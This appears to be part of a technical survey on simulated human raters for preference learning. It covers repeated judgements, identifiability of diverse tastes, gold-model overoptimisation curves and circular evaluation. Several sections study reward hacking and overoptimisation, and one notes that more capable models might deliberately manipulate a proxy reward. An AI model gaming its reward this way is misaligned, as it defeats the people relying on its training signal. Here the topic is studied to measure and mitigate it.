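So far p has described a randomly chosen reader, so it can't show why readers split evenly between two summaries. Each reader may be undecided, or half may firmly prefer one summary and half the other. The table shows three groups of readers, each split 50–50 on the same pair.

| | Undecided readers | Two firm camps | Two less firm camps |
|---|---|---|---|
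| Chance of choosing summary A | 50% for everyone | 100% for half, 0% for half | 90% for half, 10% for half |
| Two different readers disagree | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The same reader disagrees with their own earlier answer | 50% | 0% | 18% |

We can separate these groups by asking the same people again, but not by asking more people once each. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that the gap between the two disagreement rates measures exactly the lasting differences between people. With probabilities from 0 to 1, the gap is twice the variance of the readers' individual probabilities. In the last column, that variance is 0.16 and the gap is 32 percentage points.

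The distinction between undecided readers and two firm camps matters whenever a simulated reader answers more than once. A simulator that draws every answer from the pooled 50% treats each reader as undecided, but if the readers are in two firm camps, one answer from a reader would predict all of that reader's later ones. Giving every simulated reader a fixed opinion is the opposite mistake, and it makes personalisation look easier than it is.

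Some readers may also have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer. An option to decline exposes these readers, whereas repeating the question doesn't, because their answers look just like those of people who waver between two real preferences. Saravanan and colleagues show that ordinary single choices, repeated choices by the same person and an option to decline are together enough to separate the average preference, the lasting disagreement and the share of people with no preference.

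In practice, this means having several people judge each item once, showing some items to the same people again, and allowing "no preference" in at least part of the study. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeats on a smaller calibration set while ordinary choices supply most of the data. They simulated the decision whether to average out disagreement, personalise, or ask for more information, using 512 ordinary answers per question and 2 to 64 of each additional kind. A rule that used only ordinary answers did little better than chance, and only a rule that also used both repeats and answers with a "no preference" option reliably made every decision correctly. The simulated answers came from the same formulas as the proofs, so the experiment illustrates the theory but doesn't test it on people.

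Without repeated judgments of the same item, an analyst has to assume something about how preferences are distributed. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, assumes that a small number of preferences produced the choices, with occasional errors. The method looks for the explanation with the fewest preferences and the fewest unexplained choices. Under suitable conditions it recovers the right number of preferences, but a population with many different tastes would violate its assumption.

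### How dependence inflates agreement

The formula for Var(p) works only if the second answer is independent of the first, given the item. Suppose that with probability m the second answer simply copies the first, and otherwise it is fresh. Then

E[z1z2] = E[p²] + m × E[p(1 − p)],

and the estimated variance is too large by the last term. In world A, if a third of second answers are copies, the two answers agree 75% of the time and the estimated variance is 0.0625. These are the figures for world B. A researcher would conclude that half the pairs, or some similar share, are clear-cut, when in fact every pair is equally uncertain.

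When one person judges the same pair twice, the two answers may not be independent, because people who recognise the pair may repeat their earlier choice to appear consistent. Researchers reduce this risk by waiting, hiding the earlier answer and mixing the repeated pair with others. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to judge the same pairs of chatbot responses again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If every comparison were equally uncertain and ties were not allowed, this rate would mean that people chose the response they usually favour about 80% of the time. That estimate is rough, because the sample is small and participants could also answer "about the same". Consistency was low when the original answer was only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only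 on pairs in which someone had rated one response "much better". A simulator fitted only to such pairs would answer too consistently on ordinary ones.

Reversing the order of the two responses prevents the position effects described earlier from looking like consistent preferences. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate how similar two responses were, then rate them again after a long delay with the order reversed. Annotators gave exactly the same rating on a five-point scale in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for similarity of form and 19 for similarity of meaning. Because these ratings concern similarity, they provide little evidence about how stable preferences are, but the design would suit preference data equally well.

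When different people judge an item, they may influence one another. An annotator who can see earlier votes may follow them, and two who discuss a difficult pair may settle on one answer. The copying formula applies here too. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because ten people who follow the first voter provide only one independent judgement.

Shared instructions can raise agreement even when each annotator decides alone. If the guidelines say to prefer the shorter response when both are correct, annotators will agree on many pairs that would divide readers who had never seen the guidelines. That agreement is real, but only among people following the rule. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which paraphrasing the guidelines reduced agreement between annotators from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same. (Kappa measures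 agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.) The paper's own study, with ten annotators, found a similar drop of 0.07. Part of the agreement among annotators with identical guidelines therefore comes from the wording.

Repeated answers from a language model are an extreme case of shared influence. Padmakumar and colleagues sampled ten judgements per pair from Llama-3 70B as a cheaper substitute for several annotators, so the disagreement among the judgements reflects that one model's uncertainty and sampling settings. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a kappa of 0.89 for agreement between five runs of identical prompts, but only 0.39 at a sampling temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes a model choose its words more randomly.

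### Recovering different tastes from few answers per person

People rarely judge the same pair many times, so researchers want to learn about individual tastes from a few answers to different questions. Whether this works depends on how many answers each person gives, how many options each question has, and what the researchers assume.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives a simple case of failure. Half the users have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half. If one half chooses A with probability 0.9, the other half chooses it with probability 0.1, so every comparison splits 50–50 overall. If each user answers only one question, this population looks the same as one in which every user is indifferent between the options, however many users take part.

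A single choice among three options can distinguish users with opposing preferences from indifferent users. Suppose three responses differ only in length. Half the users give the short, medium and long responses rewards of −2, 0 and 2, and the other half give them 2, 0 and −2. When users choose between any two responses, they split evenly, as indifferent users would. When they choose among all three, only about 12% pick the medium response, because every user prefers either the short or the long one. If all users were indifferent, a third would pick it.

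Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier econometrics result to show that this works in general if rewards are a weighted sum of known features, the responses vary enough in those features, users' tastes are unrelated to the questions they receive, and extreme tastes are sufficiently rare. In their test, simulated users with opposite personalities chose between real phrases from a personality questionnaire. Predictions for the two opposed groups were right 58.4% of the time with three-way choices, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% with two-way choices. This was still less than half of the improvement needed to match a model that knew each user's group, which reached 76.0% and 77.3%.

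Having each person make many different two-way comparisons also works, but the number has to grow with the number of features, which is impractical for a large reward model with thousands of them. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, study a model in which each person prefers the item closer to their ideal, and everyone shares the same unknown measure of distance. If items have d features and each person answers far fewer than d questions, even infinitely many people reveal nothing about that measure, unless the items vary in only a few ways. Each person then needs to answer only enough questions to cover those.

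Longer rankings help to separate groups for a related reason. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, consider four responses and two equal groups of people. One group ranks them A, B, C, D and the other B, A, D, C. If each person ranks only two or three responses, the results are identical to those from groups that rank them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. The data show that people disagree over A and B and over C and D, but not whether those who prefer A to B also tend to prefer C to D. Only rankings of all four responses show this. In general, rankings of at most 2k − 1 responses can fail to identify k groups. In a synthetic test, using pairwise choices to assign people to three or four groups was no better than guessing.

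These are worst cases, and typical populations can be easier. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes strict identifiability, where every set of parameters has a unique solution, from generic identifiability, which allows rare exceptions. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry groups is generically identifiable. This is plausible because ten items, for example, give 45 win rates, while two groups have only 19 unknowns: nine reward differences for each group and the groups' relative size.

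This result is of limited use for text data. It requires exactly two groups, each following the Bradley-Terry formula, and accurate win rates for a fixed set of items. A typical text dataset has thousands of prompts, each with its own two responses and one judgment. Distinguishing the groups would also take very large samples if the population is close to an exception, such as a 51–49 split between opposite tastes. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011) find in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* that without assumptions of this kind, choice data only narrow down the possible mix of preferences.

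#### How many repeats a correct average needs

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous choices can't reveal even the average reward across people, which is all some researchers want. Aiyer and Shao credit *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) with a similar result for one comparison per user. In the earlier example with a 70–30 split between readers, summary A won most comparisons although B had the higher average reward.

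Aiyer and Shao work out how many times each person must judge the same pair to correct this. One of their methods scores each person's d answers as H(w) − H(d − w), where w is the number of wins for A and H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, with H(0) = 0. Averaged over many people, the score approaches the true average reward difference as d grows. In the 70–30 example, the average score still favours A when each reader answers seven times and first favours B at eight. To detect a difference in average reward as small as Δ, the number of repeats per person must grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), and no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. A more obvious method, which limits each person's estimated reward difference to the allowed range and then averages over people, requires a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ².

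It is hard to get eight independent answers from one reader about one pair, because remembering earlier answers affects later ones. Aiyer and Shao's semi-synthetic test avoids this difficulty by assuming independence. They sorted prompts from Chatbot Arena into 30 clusters, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the votes in each, rescaled the scores, and drew as many independent answers as each method required. When they reweighted the clusters to make the problem harder, the obvious method needed many more repeats, while the others were barely affected. This result supports the mathematics under realistic variation between topics, but it provides no evidence that real users' repeated answers are independent. An earlier Arena release had fewer than three votes per user in total.

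### Fitting on one judgement and testing on another

Repeated judgements also give researchers a cleaner way to check a simulator. A model that memorises one answer to every pair matches those answers perfectly, but it matches a second set only as often as two readers agree, which is 62.5% of the time in world A and 75% in world B. A model that always picks the expert's choice matches 75% of the answers in both worlds. When tested on second answers, the memoriser therefore does worse than this model in world A and no better in world B.

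Two answers also let us measure a simulator's error separately from the randomness of the answers. Let f be the simulator's probability for a pair. With one answer, the average squared error is (p − f)² + p(1 − p), so even a perfect simulator appears to make errors. With two independent answers, the product (z1 − f)(z2 − f) averages (p − f)². For a simulator that predicts 75% for every pair, the average is 0 in world A and 0.0625 in world B, a typical error of 25 percentage points per pair. Ordinary calibration checks would show no error in either world.

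The agreement ceiling is the highest accuracy any predictor can reach. For a single new answer, it is the average of max(p, 1 − p), because the best strategy is to predict the more likely response. Researchers often use the rate at which two annotators agree instead, but this is usually too low. In world A, annotators agree 62.5% of the time, but a predictor can reach 75% accuracy. In world B, both figures are 75%. If a is the average agreement rate, the ceiling is between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

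For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this agreement rate as a practical upper bound on accuracy. Because its model reaches 65.68%, it concludes that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs. But with 71.4% agreement, the best possible accuracy at predicting one expert's answer could be as high as 82.7%, so the model may have much more room to improve than the paper suggests.

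The ceiling also depends on the predictor's inputs. If half of readers always choose one response and half always choose the other, no predictor can be right about an anonymous reader more than 50% of the time, but one that is given each reader's group can be right every time. A personalised method can therefore exceed the ceiling for a shared reward model, and its own ceiling depends on how consistently each person answers.

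### Datasets with repeated judgements

Few public preference datasets have more than one human judgement per item. Those that do usually have either several people judge the same item or one person judge it several times, but not both.

| Dataset | Repeated judgements | Reported disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 people rate both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs | 24% of pairs diverge |
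| MultiPref | 4 people compare each of about 10,000 pairs | 39% of pairs diverge |
| PRISM | The same person scores very similar or identical exchanges | 19.9% of 683 repeats differ by 15 points or more |
| PluriHarms | The same person rates the harm of similar prompts | 35.7% of 673 repeats differ by 15 points or more |

The figures for HelpSteer2 and MultiPref come from *Diverging Preferences*, which counts a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, but leaves out cases where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Agreement was modest, with a weighted kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref. Both datasets consist mainly of requests from real users, whereas the prompts in AlpacaFarm's set of repeated judgements are synthetic.

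The researchers read samples of contested pairs to find out why people disagreed. Length was a factor in 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases and 38% of the MultiPref cases, and errors in the responses were a factor in 24% and 14%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects personal taste. This is plausible, but it rests on their reading of the examples. Each judgement of a pair came from a different person, so the judgements can't show how many annotators would have changed their minds if asked again.

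Repeated labels are useful only if they are still in the data when the simulator is fitted. The original HelpSteer2 release left out pairs with high disagreement, so a simulator fitted to it would learn from too few contested choices. Replacing several answers with their majority vote also removes information about disagreement. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, a reward model trained on majority votes gave its higher-scoring response an average probability of 66% on MultiPref and 67% on HelpSteer2. Training on every individual answer lowered these figures to 58% and 63%, closer to an even split. However, even models trained on every answer predicted about as strong a preference on pairs where annotators favoured different responses as on pairs where they agreed.

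In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined how consistently individual annotators rate similar prompts. They searched two datasets for similar prompts rated by the same annotator, using a measure of semantic similarity with a maximum of 1. The threshold was 0.9 for PRISM, which contains exact repeats, and 0.7 for PluriHarms, which doesn't. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

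One PRISM annotator scored the same greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This was among 44 inconsistent cases where the prompt, response and model were identical, with an average difference of 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so they show how large the changes can be but not how common they are. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, compared with 19.9% overall, which suggests that annotators who rated many similar pairs were more consistent than those who rated few.

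The PluriHarms rate needs more caution because it comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, one prompt was meaningfully more harmful than the other, so some difference in the ratings was appropriate. For the three pairs with equivalent meanings, 29.2% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. Even this figure combines annotators' inconsistency with their sensitivity to wording, because they never saw the same prompt twice.

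In PluriHarms, annotators with above-average consistency rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a directional bias that symmetric random noise can't represent. The scale's upper limit may explain part of the difference, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If the bias is real, a simulator that adds the same random error to every person's answers would get both the disagreement and the average rating wrong.

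## What can be measured with a simulated human that is hard to measure with real ones?

Researchers know a simulator's preference probabilities exactly, so they can measure small differences between learners that would be hard to detect from people's choices. Suppose a policy's true win rate is 52%. One human choice on each of 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, too large to tell 52% from 50% reliably. If researchers instead use the simulator's exact probability for each prompt, and these probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error falls to 0.6 points.

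Researchers can repeat a whole experiment, or change one factor and keep everything else the same, including the simulated person. They can also collect far more judgements than people could give. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) scored 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Generating and scoring these 12.5 million answers took about 700 hours on a graphics processor. A person who spent one minute on each would need about a century of full-time work.

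### Overoptimization curves

These advantages matter most in research on overoptimisation, which happens when training pushes a proxy reward so far that the true reward levels off or falls. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) showed this effect with human labellers, who compared human-written summaries of Reddit posts with summaries from policies optimised to different degrees against a reward model. As optimisation increased, the labellers' preference for the policies' summaries first rose and then fell, and the reward model's predictions eventually ran opposite to human preferences. The study traced this curve for one reward model. To learn how the curve changes with the model's size or training data, researchers would need new human judgements for every setting.

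Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, solved this problem by replacing the labellers with a fixed "gold" reward model. This 6-billion-parameter model came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models on human preferences. A policy generated pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the response with the higher gold reward. The team had also tried sampling labels from the gold model's probabilities, but the results were noisier. They held out 10% of the comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and the gold reward.

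They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy. This is the average logarithm of how much more likely the optimised policy makes its own responses than the initial policy did. For best-of-n sampling, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000 and 10.0 when n is 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain in gold reward, the two formulas are

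Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constant α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly that rise slows and then reverses. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is a gain of 1 at d = 2, or n ≈ 150. By n = 60,000 the gain has fallen to 0.66, although the proxy reward has kept rising.

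Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the gold rewards accurately. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. The team picked it from several candidates because it extrapolated better, and it can't be right very close to the initial policy, where its slope is infinite.

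Both constants for best-of-n sampling changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. In reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every proxy, and only β fell as the proxies grew. Increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters reduced the benefit of optimisation but hardly moved the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. More passes through the same data made little difference. The loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, while a single pass through 8,000 comparisons brought it down to 0.655.

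Random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Responses that score 2 above average on the proxy should then average 1 above average on the gold model. Selecting for a higher proxy reward would therefore still raise the gold reward, though only by half as much. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

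One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. Out of 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which had a gold reward of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes. The gold model scored that sentence at 0.55, higher than the correct answer, so the gold reward can be treated as the truth only within the experiment.

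The main limitation the paper identifies is that its design measures the gap between the proxy and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. The paper adds that the results may not transfer to people because reward models are substantially correlated with each other. It also says the curves might not hold for more capable models that deliberately manipulate the proxy, which the models it tested were too weak to do.

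### How the gain grows with the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no equally tidy rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one by treating the rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws is about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses and contains no information about any others, so it can support only a limited gain. The KL divergence K from the initial policy sets a separate limit of σ√(2K). Together,

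gain ≤ σ√(2 min(log(1 + 2pM), K)),

where p is the share of responses that could answer a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve growth of this order, so the rule simplifies to √min(log M, K). The allowed divergence should therefore grow in line with log M. The rule also implies very slow returns from data. Ignoring the constants, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

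To test the rule, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and 1,000 real prompts from Chatbot Arena. A language model wrote 300 pairs of responses to each prompt, giving 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any n.

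For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The first two are hard to tell apart because they are very nearly linear functions of each other over this range of M. For the larger proxies, √log M accounted for 98.9% and 97.2% of the variation and predicted significantly better than log M.

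Aouad and colleagues then repeated the experiment with labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them. They kept the same starting models, order of comparisons and test responses, so only the noise differed. No study could control human labellers this precisely. The fit for the smallest proxy dropped to 95.1%, slightly below the 95.4% for log M. For the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy, it was 96.3%, slightly above the fit for log M. The experiment gives strong evidence that gains grow far more slowly than √M, but the results with realistic noise don't establish the exact formula.

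The design also limits how M can be interpreted. The team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Someone with 600 human labels would normally spread them over hundreds of prompts. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. The team leaves policy training and human preferences to future work.

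### Testing remedies for overoptimization

Researchers can also use a gold model to test whether a remedy for overoptimization works. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and reduced the reward of responses on which the proxies disagreed. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that the AlpacaFarm team had fitted to human preferences. With exact labels, overoptimization was hard to see in best-of-n sampling, which is consistent with AlpacaFarm's finding that overoptimization depended on variability among annotators. After they flipped 25% of the labels, single proxies were overoptimized. Penalizing disagreement prevented this and improved the final gold reward by up to about 75%.

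The penalty can't help when all the proxies make the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found several such mistakes that ensembles failed to correct. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble with a shared bias converges to the policy that is best for the biased reward, so adding more proxies doesn't remove the bias.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) tested a remedy that needs only one proxy reward model. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average proxy rewards more likely and the rest less likely. A proxy error does the most damage when it puts a response on the wrong side of the average. The method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the proxy's final layer would have to change to move a response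 across the average. If a small change would be enough, the response gets little weight, or even a negative one.

The table shows how often a one-billion-parameter policy's Reddit summaries beat human-written ones. Skywork, the gold model, labelled the training data. Gemma, a language model from a different family, judged the same policies afterwards. BSPO and AdvPO are earlier remedies.

| Training method | Win rate judged by Skywork | Win rate judged by Gemma |
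|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.0% | 13.3% |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 21.9% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 25.1% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 43.7% |

The policy scored 15.7% with Skywork before any reinforcement learning, so the ensemble made it worse. Larger proxies in the ensemble didn't help. But on AlpacaFarm's instructions, the same penalty beat ordinary reinforcement learning with both policies tested, in one case by 38.3% to 26.9%. The ensemble also had only three members, whereas Coste and colleagues found that four or five work better.

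Most of SignCert-PO's 39-point lead over ordinary reinforcement learning at the end of training would disappear if a team knew when to stop. Ordinary training's win rate peaked at 55.8% before collapsing, while SignCert-PO's peaked at 62.1%. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings by its gold win rate on the test prompts. To do the same without a gold model, a team would need a new round of human judgements for every setting it tried.

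### Which findings survive with real people?

Some findings from a gold-model experiment hold only if the gold model closely resembles people, while others require less resemblance. The table lists four kinds of claim, from most to least secure.

| Claim | Example | What must also be true of people |
|---|---|---|
| An effect can occur | Gold reward falls while proxy reward rises | A proxy for their preferences has exploitable errors |
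| A method fails under favourable conditions | Proxies learn little from 2,000 exact labels | Their preferences are no easier to learn |
| A curve has a certain shape | Peak gold reward grows with √log M | Their rewards and the proxy's errors are distributed similarly |
| A constant has a certain value | The best n is 150 | Their noise, tastes and reward scale match the gold model's |

A single clear case is enough to show that an effect can occur, even if the gold model doesn't closely resemble any real person. If a policy can exploit errors in a proxy trained on a perfectly consistent judge, there is little reason to expect a proxy trained on inconsistent people to be free of such errors. The 2020 experiment with human labellers confirms that overoptimization happens with people. These results don't establish how often it happens, and Coste and colleagues had difficulty finding it with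 exact labels.

A method that fails under favourable simulated conditions is also likely to fail with human feedback. A gold model gives consistent labels when they are deterministic, uses one reward for all readers, and often has the same architecture as the proxy. If a proxy learns almost nothing from 2,000 of these labels, it will probably learn no more from 2,000 human labels. This argument fails if people follow a simpler rule than the gold model, such as always preferring the shorter summary. It also applies only to the conditions tested. The ensemble's results show that a disagreement penalty can make a policy worse, but not that it usually does. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because the method may have worked only because the conditions were favourable.

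The general shape of the overoptimization curve has held under some changes in setup. Coste and colleagues reproduced the main trends with different policies, proxies and gold models, and the human labellers' preferences also rose and then fell. The exact formulas are less certain, partly because studies with people usually measure win rates instead of rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, reward advantages of 1, 2 and 3 over a reference response give win rates of 73%, 88% and 95%. Equal gains in reward produce shrinking gains in win rate, so a curve that fits one measure generally won't fit the other, though a clear rise and fall should still be visible in both.

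Constants are the least secure because they depend on nearly every detail of the experiment. Gao and colleagues rescaled their gold rewards to have a variance of 1, so the units of α and β have no direct human equivalent. If a share e of labels flips at random, a learner needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to get the same information, so flipping 25% of them would raise a threshold of 2,000 comparisons to 8,000. Constants also change with the artificial judge. SignCert-PO beat ordinary reinforcement learning with all three judges, but its lead was 39 points with Skywork, 30 with Gemma and 50 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

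Extrapolation makes this worse. Asghari and colleagues' projected 1,000-fold saving in labels is a constant of this kind, and it lies well outside the range they tested. Small errors can also have large practical effects within the tested range. In the invented best-of-n example, the gold reward peaked at n ≈ 150, but if β were 0.35 for people instead of 0.25, the peak would be at n ≈ 20.

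## When does the evaluation become circular?

Results from a simulator can also mislead when the simulator and the learner have too much in common. If both assume that people choose in a certain way, the learner's assumption is correct by construction in the simulation, so its success there is little evidence about people. The two can be linked in several ways, each with its own remedy. They can share a model form, a dataset, a judge, or a pretrained base, or a researcher may have picked one to suit the other.

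### The inverse crime

Physicists and imaging researchers call this problem the "inverse crime". In an inverse problem, researchers infer hidden causes from their measured effects, such as an object's shape from the waves it scatters. To test a method, they often choose a shape, compute the waves it would scatter, and check whether the method recovers the shape. Wirgin (2018), in *The inverse crime*, defines the crime as using the same or very nearly the same theoretical ingredients to generate the data and to invert them. The expression comes from a textbook by Colton and Kress, who warned that this makes the inversion trivial and that the program generating the data should have "no connection" to the one inverting them. Preference learning is also an inverse problem, with choices as the effects and rewards as the causes.

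Wirgin argues that the inverse crime is not always trivial and that researchers need not always avoid it. For example, suppose a hidden quantity p lies between 0 and 1 and the measurement is p − p². If p is 0.3, the measurement is 0.21. A solver that uses the same formula finds two answers, 0.3 and 0.7. The matched test therefore reveals a real difficulty, because one measurement cannot determine p. A solver that wrongly assumes the measurement equals p finds only one answer, 0.21, which is 30% too low. Wirgin also gives a physical example. The reflection of a wave at a single frequency determines a mirror's position only up to a whole number of half-wavelengths, but a second frequency identifies the right position.

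A matched test, like other simulations under favourable conditions, is therefore more informative when the learner fails. Failure means that the learner is faulty or that the questions cannot reveal the preferences it is meant to learn, as when users with opposite tastes each answer one two-way question and their combined answers look like indifference. In *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of a technique for imaging the inside of the body from voltages on its surface, Lionheart recommends the matched test as a natural first check that a program works, followed by tests on simulated data from an independent model.

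### A shared form of model

Most simulators for text generate answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, and most learners assume the same formula when they fit reward models. Suppose one pair of responses has a reward gap of 4 and another has a gap of 1. With enough Bradley-Terry answers, the learner recovers both gaps. If 10% of the answers were instead random because people weren't paying attention, a learner that still assumed Bradley-Terry would underestimate both gaps.

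| | Gap of 4 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Better response wins, Bradley-Terry answers | 98.2% | 73.1% |
| Better response wins, 10% of answers random | 93.4% | 70.8% |
| Gap the learner infers from the second row | 2.65 | 0.89 |

More data would not help, because the learner's win rates are already accurate and the error comes from inferring rewards from them. Rescaling the rewards wouldn't help either, because the large gap has shrunk by a third and the small one by only a ninth. This uneven shrinkage can change which responses a policy learns to write. Suppose a style of answer gains 4 on one prompt in four and loses 1 on the other three, for an average gain of 0.25. With 10% random answers, the learner estimates the average gain at almost zero. With 20%, it infers gaps of 2.05 and 0.78, estimates the average gain at −0.07 and rejects the better style.

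Random answers also make the result depend on which questions the learner asks. Suppose summary A is better than B by 2, and B is better than C by 2. If 10% of answers are random, a learner that compares only neighbours infers a gap of 1.68 for each pair and puts A ahead of C by 3.36. A learner that compares A with C directly infers 2.65. With pure Bradley-Terry answers, both would infer 4. A simulator that shares the learner's formula therefore hides a risk specific to active selection, which is that when the formula is wrong, the choice of questions affects the learner's final estimates as well as how fast it learns.

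*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists cycles as another way people depart from the formula. In a cycle, people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A because a different quality decides each comparison. No set of Bradley-Terry rewards can produce a cycle. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four responses in which a cycle reverses a conclusion. B beats D in 98% of comparisons, D beats C in 94%, and C beats B in 64%, while A loses to all three by varying margins. When A and B are each compared with C and D, the average log-odds of winning favour A and B. However, the Bradley-Terry rewards that best fit the same preferences are higher on average for C and D. The numbers were invented for a proof, so the example shows that a reversal is possible but not how often one happens.

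A study can avoid this circularity by having the simulator answer in ways the learner doesn't assume, using lapses, position effects, cycles or several groups of readers, and reporting whether the ranking of methods changes. It also has to describe the noise exactly. Lionheart complains that "5% random noise was added" may mean 5% of the largest measurement or 5% of each one. Preference studies have a similar ambiguity, because flipping 10% of labels produces as many wrong labels, on average, as replacing 20% of them with coin tosses. Lionheart also warns against adding independent errors of equal size to every measurement when real errors are correlated. Errors in text comparisons would be correlated if, for example, a group of readers all overrated long answers.

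### Shared data

Human answers can leak from the simulator to the learner. Suppose readers are evenly split on each of 1,000 pairs and the dataset records one answer per pair. Nobody who hasn't seen these answers can predict more than half of them on average. But a flexible simulator can memorise them, and a learner that trains on the simulator's labels for the same pairs may then match far more than half of the recorded answers. Accuracy above the ceiling set by human agreement is a sign of leakage.

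Researchers can prevent circularity by splitting the human data into three parts that share no items. They fit the simulator to one part, let the learner query the simulator about items in another, and score the learner against human answers in the last. They also need to check whether the learner's starting model was trained on the same public dataset, because this may make the learner appear to need very few labels.

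Leakage can be harder to see when nobody recorded how the data were processed. *Subtle Data Crimes* (Tamir, Wang and Lustig, 2021) studied algorithms that build magnetic resonance images from incomplete scanner measurements. Raw measurements are scarce, so many teams download finished images and compute the measurements a scanner would have made. The scanner's software has often already enlarged these images by padding the measurements with zeros. Tamir and colleagues trained and tested three types of algorithm on the same knee scans with different amounts of padding. Padding to twice the original size, a common default, reduced the measured error by 26% to 42%, although the algorithms were no better at their task.

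A second experiment used JPEG-compressed versions of the images. At the default compression setting, a neural network's error fell by 30% in one example, although its images looked much the same as before. The reference images had been compressed the same way, so the error measure could not reflect what compression had removed.

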